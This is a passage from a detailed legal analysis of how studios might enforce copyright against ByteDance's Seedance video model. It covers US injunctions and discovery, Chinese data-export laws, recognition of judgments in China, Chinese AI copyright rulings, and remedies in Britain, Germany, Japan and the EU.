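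Very large damages figures come from claims over training, where a developer may have copied a whole catalogue. Claims over output involve far fewer works. A judge may well treat a clip of SpongeBob as infringing one work, however many episodes Paramount has registered, because the clip copies a character. So if ByteDance made its training copies in China, US copyright law may not reach the claim that could produce the largest award.

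### What an injunction could stop

Section 502 of the Copyright Act lets a court grant an injunction on reasonable terms to prevent infringement, but winning the case does not guarantee one. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, the copyright owner must show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money would not make up for it, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest.

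The dispute would mostly be about irreparable harm, which the Ninth Circuit no longer presumes in copyright cases. *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017) helps Disney here. In that case the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against a company that streamed films with the swearing and nudity filtered out. VidAngel's unlicensed service had undermined the studios' control over their films and their dealings with paying licensees. ByteDance would argue that a studio willing to license its characters to OpenAI has put a price on them, so money would be adequate compensation. This argument has some force, but choosing who may use Darth Vader, and for what, is a large part of what Disney sells.

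An injunction would probably cover only the US service, since US copyright law does not apply to clips made and watched in China. A judge could order ByteDance to stop generating listed characters for users in the United States, to block prompts and uploads used to request those characters, or to withdraw Seedance from CapCut in the United States until the filters worked.

Motorola's case against the radio maker Hytera is probably the best guide to what an American court can do to a Chinese company. In February 2020 a jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million, which the judge later cut to $543.7 million. The judge refused Motorola's request for a permanent ban on sales of the radios, citing the difficulties of a worldwide injunction during the pandemic, and instead ordered Hytera to pay royalties of $80.32 per radio and $378.16 per repeater, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern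 District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Motorola had trade secret claims as well as copyright claims, and American trade secret law applies more readily than copyright law to conduct abroad, so a studio with only copyright claims could expect less.

Hytera also released redesigned radios and argued that the royalty order did not cover them. In August 2025, three years after the order and following a week-long hearing, the judge found that the new radios were substantially the same product. She held Hytera in contempt and ordered it to pay $59.3 million in royalties plus $11.2 million in interest. AI developers replace their models far more often than radio makers redesign radios. An injunction that named only Seedance 2.0 might be obsolete within months, so a studio would want one that covered any ByteDance service producing the characters listed in the injunction.

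### How contempt works

A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court. For civil contempt, the judge can impose fines that grow until the company complies and order it to compensate the other side. The judge cannot have anyone arrested in Beijing, but these penalties can be expensive for a company with staff, customers and bank accounts in the United States.

US court sanctions can work quickly against a Chinese defendant, as they did against Hytera. The company had asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that its redesigned radios did not infringe, and an American judge ordered it to drop the suit. When Hytera continued, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (2024) fined it $1 million a day, payable to the court. The judge also suspended Hytera's worldwide sales of two-way radios, the National Law Review reported. Hytera then moved to withdraw the Chinese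 suit, and the appeals court put the sanctions on hold.

Hytera responded within weeks to a threat to its sales, but Motorola has had much less success in getting paid. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) records that Hytera failed to put about $49 million in royalties into escrow. Law360's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. et al v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd. et al* reports that in July 2025, more than five years after the verdict, Motorola said Hytera still owed hundreds of millions of a $489 million debt and had sold a subsidiary without telling the court. The copyright part of the award has also shrunk. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* summarises the appeals court's order to recalculate it, after which Motorola reduced its request from $46 million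 to $14.6 million.

### Destroying or retraining the model

Section 503 lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of the "articles" used to reproduce them. Congress had printing plates, moulds and film negatives in mind. A studio could argue that a trained model is such an article, or that the model contains copies of the studio's films.

No US court is known to have ordered a developer to destroy a generative model for copyright infringement. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete algorithms built on improperly obtained personal data, including the photo app maker Everalbum in 2021, but through settlements under consumer protection law. Anthropic's settlement with book authors required it to destroy its pirated book files but not its models.

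A judge would hesitate to order Seedance destroyed, because the model also has lawful uses and retraining it without the studios' films could cost a great deal. If ByteDance had trained the model in China, the company would also argue that it was lawful where it was made. A judge would probably order filters first and consider harsher measures only if the filters failed. Deletion is more plausible for a copy on an American server, which a court can control, though ByteDance would still have the original in Beijing.

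### What a studio could demand to see

In discovery, each side can demand relevant documents that the other possesses or controls, even if they are stored abroad. A studio suing ByteDance would want the list of training datasets, records of how the company obtained them and where it copied them, and logs showing which users asked for videos of Iron Man and from which country. Much of the argument about whether any infringement took place in the United States would depend on these records.

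The studios' case against Midjourney, an American company, shows how much a developer may have to hand over. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a protocol that the two sides had negotiated, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). Midjourney must identify every place it stores the data used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, then copy all of that data, with captions and metadata, into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. A named person must swear that nothing is missing, and the studios can question that person under oath.

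Midjourney agreed to this procedure, so the order is weak evidence of what a judge would impose on a company that opposed it. But Midjourney had no foreign law it could cite to justify refusing, and a refusal would have led to sanctions in its home country.

Discovery can also be uncomfortable for the studios. Midjourney asked for documents about the studios' own development and use of generative AI, and for the prompts whose results Disney left out of the complaint. It did not get those prompts, according to Tushnet's *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used that didn’t* (2026).

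### Chinese limits on handing over data

ByteDance could object that Chinese law forbids it to comply with US discovery requests. Under article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, no one may give data stored in mainland China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. Violators can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $740,000 in 2022, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *China’s New Data Security Law in U.S. Discovery Disputes*). In serious cases the authorities can also suspend a business or revoke its licences, which would be a much greater threat to ByteDance than the fine.

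Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law sets a similar rule for personal information. Films used for training would fall mainly under the Data Security Law, while logs of what named users typed would probably fall under both. China's Civil Procedure Law also restricts foreigners from collecting evidence in the country. Published guidance from the Ministry of Justice, discussed in Winston & Strawn's *When US Discovery Meets China's New Data and Privacy Laws*, treats such transfers as a matter of judicial assistance between states.

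A State Council regulation on foreign-related intellectual property disputes has been in force since 1 May 2025. Under Article 13, Chinese companies in lawsuits abroad must follow the rules on state secrets, data security, personal information and technology exports, and get any legally required approval, before they supply evidence. The regulation also provides for countermeasures when foreign countries use such disputes "to contain and suppress China" (Schwegman's translation, *Regulations of the State Council on the Settlement of Foreign-Related Intellectual Property*, 2025). An ordinary copyright suit by Disney shouldn't trigger the countermeasures, but ByteDance could still cite the regulation as proof that Beijing takes the matter seriously.

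The official route for getting evidence from China is the Hague Evidence Convention. An American court sends a letter of request to China's Ministry of Justice, and a Chinese court collects the evidence. But China accepts requests for pre-trial discovery of documents only if they clearly list the documents and the documents are directly and closely connected with the case. A studio that doesn't know what ByteDance's datasets are called would find it hard to write such a list.

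### How American judges treat the Chinese laws

American judges do not have to use the Convention first. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not deprive an American court of the power to order a party to produce evidence. The judge weighs five factors:

- how important the documents are to the case
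- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether the plaintiff can get it some other way
- whether refusing would harm American interests more than complying would harm those of the foreign state

The Ninth Circuit also considers the hardship to the party and whether an order is likely to work. In *Richmark v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992), it applied the test to a Beijing company that had ignored a default judgment and then refused to disclose its assets, citing China's secrecy law. The court upheld a contempt fine of $10,000 a day.

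The importance of the documents and the lack of other ways to get them would favour the studio, because only ByteDance knows what it used for training. The origin of the information would probably favour ByteDance. A request for "all training data" might not be specific enough, while a request for every file containing *Iron Man* would do better.

Judges have mostly been unsympathetic to the newer Chinese statutes. In the *Valsartan* drug litigation in New Jersey in 2021, the court reasoned that article 36 covers data given to foreign courts, whereas discovery goes to the opposing party. An Illinois court followed this reasoning in *Philips v. Buan* (2022). Transnational Litigation Blog calls the distinction something of a technicality, because the recipient will eventually want to file the documents in court.

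In *Cadence v. Syntronic* (2022), a California magistrate judge rejected a discovery objection based on China's Personal Information Protection Law. The law allows companies to process personal information without consent when they need to meet a statutory duty, and the judge counted American discovery as such a duty. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Applying China's Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests* argues convincingly that the judge misread the law. The exception removes the need for the individual's consent, but article 41 requires government approval.

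ByteDance could cite some decisions to resist discovery. In *Juul Labs v. Chou* (2022), the federal court where the studios later sued MiniMax refused to order a forensic examination of devices in China, and counted China's Data Security Law as part of the burden on the defendants. HaystackID's *Addressing Cross-Border Discovery* explains that in a shareholder suit against the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, the court applied the *Aérospatiale* factors to questions about DiDi's contacts with Chinese officials and ordered answers to only some of them. ByteDance's training data is commercially sensitive, but it has less to do with Chinese state interests than DiDi's conversations with regulators do.

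Financier Worldwide's *Navigating PRC data laws in cross-border disputes* says that good faith also matters. A company that asks Beijing for permission and shows the judge the refusal is in a better position than one that only produces a Chinese lawyer's opinion. WilmerHale's *Navigating China's Data Security Laws in US Discovery* (2024) notes that Chinese courts are generally reluctant to order production for foreign cases, so American judges have to resolve the conflict themselves.

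If ByteDance still refused, the judge could tell the jury to assume that the missing records were unfavourable, or treat certain facts as proved. The Supreme Court limited the harshest sanctions in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), where it reversed the dismissal of a Swiss company's suit because Swiss law had prevented the company from producing all its records. But it left room for adverse inferences. A jury could easily infer that ByteDance trained Seedance on *Iron Man*, but it would have less reason to infer the fact the studio would most need, that the copying took place in Virginia rather than Beijing.

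Some of the evidence may fall outside these Chinese statutes. The Data Security Law's export rule covers data stored in mainland China, so it would not apply to files at ByteDance's American laboratories or CapCut logs on a server in Singapore.

### If ByteDance ignored the lawsuit

A default judgment would let the studio avoid this dispute over evidence, because the court would treat the complaint's factual allegations as true, except those about the amount of damages. The court would still have to confirm that it had jurisdiction.

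Andres Guadamuz, a copyright lawyer quoted by The Decoder, argued that ByteDance could ignore an American suit because a default judgment is worthless unless a studio can enforce it where the company has assets. He is right about the law, but his claim that ByteDance no longer had a known presence in the United States overlooks its remaining TikTok business and its American offices.

A default judgment is also easier to attack later. ByteDance could decline to appear, wait for the studio to try to seize its property, and then argue that the judgment was void because the court lacked jurisdiction. In February the Beijing developer would have had a good chance of winning that argument. A company that appears and contests jurisdiction is bound by the ruling once its appeals are over.

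### Taking an American judgment to China

If the defendant's assets are in China, the studio needs a Chinese court to recognise the US judgment. China and the United States have no treaty on recognising judgments, so recognition depends on reciprocity, which broadly means whether American courts would recognise a Chinese judgment. For decades Chinese courts required an actual example of the foreign country's courts doing so, and they refused judgments from the United States, Japan, Britain and several other countries, according to Gan's *Introductory Note to the Conference Summary of the Symposium on Foreign-Related Commercial* (2022).

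*Liu Li v. Tao Li* (2017) was the breakthrough for enforcing American judgments in China. Liu had paid $125,000 for shares in a California company and never received them. A Los Angeles court entered a default judgment for $147,492, according to Mondaq's *Wuhan Intermediate People's Court Recognises A US Court Judgment*, and Liu asked a court in Wuhan, where the debtors had assets, to enforce it. Liu cited a case in which a federal court in California had enforced a Chinese judgment against the helicopter maker Robinson, and the Wuhan court accepted this as proof of reciprocity. A court in Nanchang had found no reciprocity based on the same case, according to NYU Law's *The Chinese Court’s Enforcement of a U.S. Civil Judgement*. Chinese courts are not bound by each other's decisions.

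Recognition has since become easier. Guidance that the Supreme People's Court adopted in 2021 and published in January 2022 lets a court find reciprocity if the foreign country's law would allow recognition of Chinese judgments, even without an actual case of such recognition. In 2025 a court in Wuxi enforced a $73 million judgment from California, according to ip fray's *Chinese court enforces $73 million U.S. judgment* (2025), which calls it the first based on reciprocity, although the Wuhan case appears to be earlier. The Shanghai High People's Court has upheld recognition of a Delaware securities fraud judgment for more than $44 million. Han Kun, the law firm that acted for the winning side, says the proceedings took seven years.

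None of these was a copyright case, and article 33 of the guidance excludes judgments on intellectual property, along with bankruptcy, unfair competition and antitrust. The stated reason is their "geographical attributes and particularity", which roughly means that such rights are tied to the country that grants them. Gan thinks the exclusion leaves a gap in the rules but does not forbid recognition, so a court can still apply the Civil Procedure Law directly.

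*Positive Cycle* (Yu, 2025) reports that a Beijing court recognised two Korean trademark judgments in December 2024. But the dispute was between two Korean companies over a contract to transfer 38 Chinese trademarks. Carrying out that contract is far less sensitive than making a Beijing company pay for infringing American copyrights.

Even without the exclusion, a studio would face other obstacles. A Chinese court can refuse the part of an award that greatly exceeds the actual loss, an obvious objection to $150,000 per work. It can also refuse if it thinks the foreign court lacked jurisdiction, and a trademark application would look like a weak basis for jurisdiction. Under the guidance, a court that relies on reciprocity must get approval from the Supreme People's Court before it rules, which would be politically delicate for a judgment against ByteDance.

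A default judgment might be even harder to enforce in China. Conflict of Laws' *List of China’s Cases on Recognition of Foreign Judgments [2025 Update]* (2026) includes a US default judgment that a Chinese court refused to recognize because the parties had agreed to arbitrate and the defendant had not waived that agreement by failing to appear. ByteDance has no reported arbitration agreement with the studios over Seedance, but a studio would still be unwise to sue in Los Angeles assuming that a Beijing court would collect the money.

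### What ByteDance owns outside China

ByteDance's main weakness as a defendant is its large business outside China. According to Sacra, its international revenue was $39 billion in 2024, including an estimated $27 billion from TikTok's American operations. China Daily reported that the foreign share of revenue rose to more than 30% in 2025, which would be over $55 billion based on Sacra's figure for total revenue. The $27 billion estimate predates the January 2026 joint venture, but ByteDance kept TikTok's US advertising and e-commerce businesses. KrASIA's *ByteDance’s global e-commerce push lifts revenue as AI costs mount* cites an estimate that TikTok Shop's American sales rose 108% in 2025.

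| Asset | Location | Main difficulty for a studio |
|---|---|---|
| 19.9% of TikTok's US joint venture | United States | A creditor may get only the payouts on the stake |
| Income from TikTok's US advertising and e-commerce | United States | Belongs to the particular companies that run the business |
| Offices, equipment and bank accounts of ByteDance Inc. | United States | Out of reach unless that company is liable |
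| CapCut and BytePlus income | Singapore companies, with some payments coming through US app stores | The companies may not have trained the model |
| TikTok's European business, with 2024 revenue of $6.3 billion | Europe | A local court must first recognise the judgment |
| TikTok Shop | Southeast Asia, Brazil and Japan | The same |

A judgment creditor can seize only what the losing defendant owns, so if the studio won against the Beijing developer alone, it could not collect from ByteDance Inc.'s bank account. A judgment against the Cayman parent would be much more valuable because the parent ultimately owns the shares in the rest of the group.

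A studio can collect most easily from assets in the United States, because it can register a federal judgment in another district without a new lawsuit. In Singapore or England, it would have to sue on the judgment as a debt. Courts there generally require that the defendant was present in the United States or submitted to the American court, so they might not enforce a default judgment against a company that stayed in Beijing.

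If the studio had won against the right company, it could probably have collected $15 million from the American business alone, and ByteDance would have had little reason to resist paying that amount. An injunction would have put more pressure on ByteDance because it could have kept Seedance's most popular characters, or the whole service, out of the American market, and the businesses in the table could have been fined for contempt if they violated it. In February, however, there would have been almost nothing for an injunction to stop. The threat became serious when ByteDance wanted to add the model to CapCut in the United States, where it would also have had to consider the possibility of discovery into its training data.

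## Suing in China or in a third country

Most of these problems arise because the studio would sue in one country while ByteDance keeps its model, records and most of its money in another. Suing in Beijing would avoid them. A Chinese court clearly has jurisdiction over a company headquartered there, can serve it without a treaty, and can enforce a judgment against its Chinese bank accounts. Chinese copyright law, unlike US law, also covers copying films onto servers in China.

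### Whether Chinese courts are open to American studios

A foreign company can win a copyright case in China. China and the United States both belong to the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Under its rule of national treatment, each member country must give authors from other members the same rights as its own authors, without requiring registration. Disney therefore has a Chinese copyright in *Iron Man* and can sue over it on the same terms as a Chinese studio.

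Disney and Pixar have already won a similar case in China over *The Autobots*, a 2015 Chinese animated film whose talking cars closely resembled the ones in *Cars*. At the end of 2016, a Shanghai court ordered the companies behind the film to pay about 1.35 million yuan, just under $200,000.

Love, Helmers and Eberhardt (2016), in *Patent Litigation in China*, studied patent suits in seven Chinese courts and found that foreign patent owners did at least as well as Chinese ones. But foreign companies with weak cases may not have sued. Few of the defendants probably mattered as much to Beijing as ByteDance, one of the country's leading AI developers, so a studio could still reasonably worry about bias.

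The Chinese rulings on generative AI do not resolve that worry. Two of them protected Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero, but The Yomiuri Shimbun's *China court awards damages over AI images resembling Ultraman* (2024) reports that the plaintiff in the first was a Chinese company licensed by the Tokyo owner. An American studio could likewise let a Chinese licensee sue.

### How a Chinese lawsuit works

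China has internet courts in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, which conduct most of a case online. A reform in November 2025 changed which disputes they hear, so a studio would have to check whether its claim belonged in the Beijing Internet Court or another Beijing court. The studio would also need a Chinese lawyer, translations of its documents and a power of attorney with an apostille, a certificate that China has accepted instead of consular authentication since November 2023.

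The studio must prove that it owns the work, that the defendant had access to it and that the clip is substantially similar. A film's credits are normally enough as initial proof of ownership. Chinese plaintiffs often have a notary watch them type the prompts and record the results, because a court is more likely to trust evidence collected this way. China has nothing like American discovery, so the studio has to gather much of its evidence before it sues.

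Under the Copyright Law, a court bases damages on the owner's loss or the infringer's profit, or on a reasonable licence fee if it cannot determine either. It can multiply the resulting sum by up to five for serious, deliberate infringement. If none of these figures is available, the court sets an amount between 500 yuan and 5 million yuan.

Chinese courts sometimes award more than 5 million yuan. In July 2026, the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld an award of 7.86 million yuan (about $1.1 million) to the streaming company iQiyi over one television drama, according to IT之家's *迅雷传播盗版《我是刑警》被判赔给爱奇艺786万元* (2026). The defendant, Xunlei, had helped users watch and store pirated copies from more than 60 websites. A US court would have awarded much less in statutory damages if it had counted the drama as one work.

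A Chinese court can also order the infringer to stop, and to destroy infringing copies and the tools mainly used to make them. In urgent cases, it can grant an interim order before trial. In February 2026, such an order would have been more useful to a studio than damages because it could have covered the service in China.

### Who is liable for a generated character

Chinese courts have awarded very little money in the main cases about AI-generated characters.

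| Case | How the images came about | Who was liable | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraman, Guangzhou, February 2024 | Users typed prompts into a website that offered another company's model | The website, directly | 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) |
| Ultraman, Hangzhou, September 2024, upheld in December | Users trained small add-on models on Ultraman pictures | The platform, for contributing to users' infringement | 30,000 yuan (about $4,200) |
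| Medusa, Shanghai, November 2025, appeal decided in April 2026 | A user trained add-on models on pictures of an animated character | The user; the platform was cleared | 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) at first instance |

The Guangzhou case most resembles someone typing "Spider-Man" into Seedance, because the user supplied only words. The court held that the website had itself reproduced and adapted Ultraman, even though it had not built the model. The licensee asked for 300,000 yuan and the removal of Ultraman from the training data, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*. According to JD Supra, the court could not order the removal because the website had not trained the model and the company that had was not a party. ByteDance trained Seedance, so it could not avoid such an order for that reason.

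The Guangzhou court also relied on China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. According to KWM's *China's first case on AIGC output infringement*, it found that the website had not taken reasonable care. The website had no complaints procedure, did not warn users against infringing copyright and did not label its images as AI-generated. The court ordered it to add measures such as keyword filters.

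The Interim Measures also require developers to train on lawfully sourced data without infringing intellectual property rights. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, which would include Seedance. Regulators enforce them, but a copyright owner can cite a breach as evidence of fault, as the Guangzhou licensee did successfully.

The defendant in the Hangzhou case was Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*. Its platform let users upload pictures and train a LoRA, a small add-on that adapts a large model to a particular character or style. Other users could then use the LoRA to generate Ultraman. The court found that the company should have known about the infringement and had not done enough to prevent it. The company had to delete the infringing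 pictures and LoRA models.

The Shanghai case also involved LoRA models, but the platform won. A user surnamed Li used more than 20 pictures of Medusa, a character from the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, to train two models, which he published and sold. OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025) reports that the platform had met its duty to take down infringing material. According to Cai and Qiu's *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (2026), the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court added on appeal that the similarity to Medusa was not obvious enough for the platform to notice with ordinary care.

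ByteDance could make the same argument about an obscure character, but not about Spider-Man. According to Chambers, Chinese courts consider how well known a work is and how easily a provider could identify an infringing image, and they expect more care from a provider that profits. The studios' February letters would also matter more in China than in the United States after *Cox*, because a Chinese platform that ignores a proper notice can be liable for what its users do.

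ByteDance's best defence would be that it acted promptly on complaints and had reasonable filters. This defence would be stronger if the user uploaded a picture of the character, as in the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases, than if they typed only a name. Chinese courts hold users responsible for what they feed into AI tools. Tianjin Daily's *把小说“喂”给AI生成漫剧？* (2026) reported a ruling that feeding someone else's novel to an AI to make an animated drama infringes copyright.

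### Whether training infringes in China

The text of the Copyright Law favours the studios. Article 24 lists the uses that do not need permission, and AI training is not among them. China also has no exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026). Cai and Qiu, of the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda, conclude that unlicensed training cannot in principle be exempt under Article 24.

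Chinese courts have favored developers more than the statute does. The Hangzhou court said that training could be fair use because its usual purpose is to learn patterns and styles, the copies are only temporary and the public never sees them. But the court required that there be no evidence that the developer trained the model to use a work's original expression, or that the training harmed the owner's legitimate interests. Mondaq's *Landmark ruling on AI-generated content and copyright infringement in China* reports that the court refused to order the deletion of all Ultraman data because users might also study or enjoy the pictures lawfully. The appeal court upheld the result but did not review the reasoning on training, because the licensee had appealed on other points.

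In the Medusa appeal, the Shanghai court avoided the fair use question by narrowing the right of reproduction. It held that training a LoRA, a model add-on, on a picture infringes that right only if the model then produces something substantially similar to the picture. The court reasoned that a LoRA stores a statistical compression of the images and may be unable to recreate any of them.

Disney could probably satisfy this test for *Iron Man*, because Seedance generated recognisable clips of the character. But if ByteDance trained on a thousand Disney films and the model's output resembled only 50 of them, the training claim would cover only those 50.

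Neither ruling concerned a developer that had trained a large model from scratch on films it collected. The court in iQiyi's suit against MiniMax may have to decide whether that infringes. iQiyi accused MiniMax of training on its material without permission and generating infringing videos, and sought only about 100,000 yuan, according to Pandaily's *iQIYI Sues Minimax for Unauthorized Use of Content in Model Training*. The small sum suggests iQiyi mainly wanted a ruling on the principle. The Xuhui District court in Shanghai had heard the case by January 2025, according to MLex's *iQIYI sues Chinese AI startup MiniMax for copyright infringement in landmark case* (2025), but no outcome is publicly known.

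### The Supreme People's Court's guidance of September 2026

China's highest court said in April 2026 that it was drafting guidance on AI disputes (Cao, 2026, *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*). It published the guidance, which has 24 articles, on 7 September, three weeks after ByteDance and the MPA announced their memorandum. The guidance does not create new law, but Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that it carries significant practical authority with lower courts.

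Article 12 would help a studio prove its case. The copyright owner must present initial evidence that the AI service generated the clip and that the clip is substantially similar to its work. If the developer denies infringement, it must provide evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. According to *最高法发布重要《意见》* (孟, 2026), Li Jian, the head of the court's intellectual property division, said developers must provide this evidence because outsiders cannot obtain it themselves.

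Suing in China could be a better way to get ByteDance's training records than American discovery. ByteDance could not use the Data Security Law to refuse an order from a court in Beijing. But the judge would decide how much detail was necessary, and might keep trade secrets from the studio's lawyers.

The guidance leaves open whether unlicensed training infringes copyright, because the drafters could not agree. Some wanted to treat it as fair use or as non-infringing, arguing that training resembles human learning and that developers could not afford to seek permission from so many owners. Others replied that a model may reproduce works or compete with them, that commercial and non-commercial training differ, and that the statute does not allow a training exception, according to Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026).

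For now the court plans to guide judges through reference cases and written answers to their questions, according to 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). A studio that sued ByteDance might therefore have obtained the first important ruling on training, but it could not have predicted the outcome. CADE's *China sets out copyright plan for 2026–2030 with AI training rules* reports that the plan also provides for rules on AI training and faster handling of cross-border copyright disputes.

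### Suing where people use Seedance

A studio can also sue in a third country where ByteDance offers Seedance. Disney has separate rights in *Iron Man* under British, German and Japanese law, and each country's courts normally award damages only for infringement in that country. This option became promising only after ByteDance added the model to CapCut.

Singapore may be a convenient place to sue because CapCut's developer is there, but its law on training favors developers. The Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for computational data analysis, including for commercial purposes, if the developer had lawful access to the works. A studio would have to show that ByteDance used pirated copies or sue over the generated clips instead.

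**Britain.** *Getty Images v. Stability AI* shows how hard it is to sue over training done abroad. Getty, a photo agency, sued Stability in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its main claim over training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim over the output because Stability had blocked the prompts at issue.

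Getty still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into Britain. British law treats an imported article as infringing if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright, so training abroad is not automatically a defence. In November 2025, the High Court accepted that an "article" could be intangible, but held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's photographs. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

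Even a successful appeal might not help much against ByteDance. Users could download Stable Diffusion, whereas ByteDance keeps Seedance on its own servers and delivers only the finished video. If those servers are outside Britain, ByteDance may not have imported the model. A studio would do better to sue over clips that ByteDance delivered to British users.

**Germany.** A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court took a very different view of what a model contains, holding that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that the memorisation was itself reproduction and that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover it. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users, responsible for the output.

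The ruling was only a first-instance decision, but GEMA won again in Munich on 31 July 2026, this time against the American music generator Suno. The court ordered Suno to disclose its unlawful gains and pay compensation, according to Xinhua's *德国法院判定美国AI音乐生成平台侵犯版权* (2026).

Under the Shanghai reasoning, a filter that reliably stopped Seedance from producing Iron Man could prevent any infringement through training. Under the Munich reasoning, a model that had memorised protected images could infringe even if the filter blocked every clip, so ByteDance might have to retrain it. A studio would still need evidence of a copy of the model in Germany, and memorisation is easier to prove for song lyrics, which a chatbot can repeat word for word, than for a superhero's appearance.

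A German judgment would also be easy to enforce elsewhere in Europe, because the other EU countries generally enforce it without a new lawsuit.

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' reservations against text and data mining, and to publish a summary of the model's training content. According to the Act's preamble, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place. The European Commission's guidelines cover text-to-video models trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, a threshold that a generator as large as Seedance probably exceeds.

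This duty comes closest to solving the problem of training abroad, but it does not give studios a claim for damages. The Commission enforces it, and since August 2026 has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on Sacra's estimate of ByteDance's 2025 revenue, 3% would be about $5.6 billion. Studios could complain to the Commission but could not make it act, and they would not receive the fines. The Act also does not make copying in Beijing an infringement of European copyright, and ByteDance could avoid the duty by keeping Seedance out of the EU.

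### Japan's response

Japan's government reacted to Seedance almost as quickly as Hollywood, after users posted videos of well-known anime characters. On 13 February, Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said the government would establish the facts and press for improvements. She said it could not overlook the use of Japanese works without their owners' permission. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate and give advice but not impose fines.

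On 18 August, Japan's Cabinet Office published draft guidelines for developers of generative AI. They ask developers to avoid pirate sites and to disclose how they collect training data and whether it includes protected material such as manga, music or films, according to IT之家's *日本公布AI草案，敦促开发者披露训练数据* (2026). The guidelines are not legally binding and apply to developers in general, so they are weak evidence of action against ByteDance.

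A lawsuit in Japan over training would be difficult to win. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act permits the use of works for data analysis if the purpose is not to enjoy the expression in them, unless this would unreasonably harm the owner. A studio could argue that a developer that trains a model to reproduce particular characters does intend that expression to be enjoyed. The studio would have a much simpler case over the generated clips, because Article 30-4 does not excuse output that copies a protected character.

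### Foreign law in an American court

A studio could also ask a judge in Los Angeles to apply Chinese copyright law to model training in Beijing. A federal court can hear a foreign-law claim between an American company and a foreign one if more than $75,000 is at stake. Applying Chinese law would avoid the territorial limits of US copyright law, but the court would still need personal jurisdiction over ByteDance.

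Disney was the defendant in one such case, *Boosey & Hawkes v. Walt Disney* (1998). A music publisher sued in New York under the laws of at least 18 countries over video sales of *Fantasia*, which uses Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*. The trial judge dismissed the foreign claims under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case if a court in another country is much better placed to hear it. The federal appeals court in New York reversed the dismissal.

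ByteDance would have a good chance of getting a claim under Chinese law dismissed on this ground. The engineers, servers and records are in China, and an American judge would have to decide a question about training on which China's Supreme People's Court has not taken a position. In *Creative Technology v. Aztech* (1995), the Ninth Circuit sent a copyright dispute between two sound card makers to Singapore, where both were based. An American studio suing at home would get more deference than the plaintiff in that case, but ByteDance could cite Disney's success over *The Autobots* as evidence that Chinese courts offer a real alternative.

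### Why the studios did not sue abroad

No studio is known to have sued ByteDance over Seedance in China or in a third country.

China was probably the best place to sue in February. Jurisdiction was certain, the service was operating there, and the Guangzhou ruling supported a claim over the output. An interim order from a Beijing court would have applied to the company that ran the model, whereas an American court might have spent a year deciding whether it had jurisdiction.

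The studios nevertheless had good reasons not to sue in China. The three AI awards together came to 90,000 yuan, less than $13,000, which would cover little of their legal fees. A ruling that training was lawful there would also have helped other Chinese developers and given MiniMax something to cite in Los Angeles. The studios need official approval to show their films in Chinese cinemas, so they may not have wanted a public fight with one of the country's largest technology companies.

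Suing in third countries would have meant hiring lawyers in each one to win orders that applied only there. ByteDance could have responded by blocking the service in that country and keeping it open elsewhere. For companies that wanted the same filters everywhere, negotiating a single agreement was cheaper, even if no court would enforce it.

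## Pressure through distributors, Congress and trade policy

ByteDance had little reason to negotiate unless refusing would harm it. A lawsuit could do that, but slowly. The studios could also get the clips removed, try to cut off the companies that sold access to Seedance, ask for help in Washington, or count on ByteDance wanting American customers for the model.

### Takedown notices

A studio that finds a Seedance clip on X can send the platform a takedown notice under section 512 of the Copyright Act. That section shields a platform from damages over what its users upload, as long as it removes infringing material promptly when the owner reports it. The platform decides whether to remove the clip, without a judge's involvement. The notice must identify the film, give the address of the clip, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. An owner's agent can send it, so the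 MPA could send notices for its members even though it could not sue over their films.

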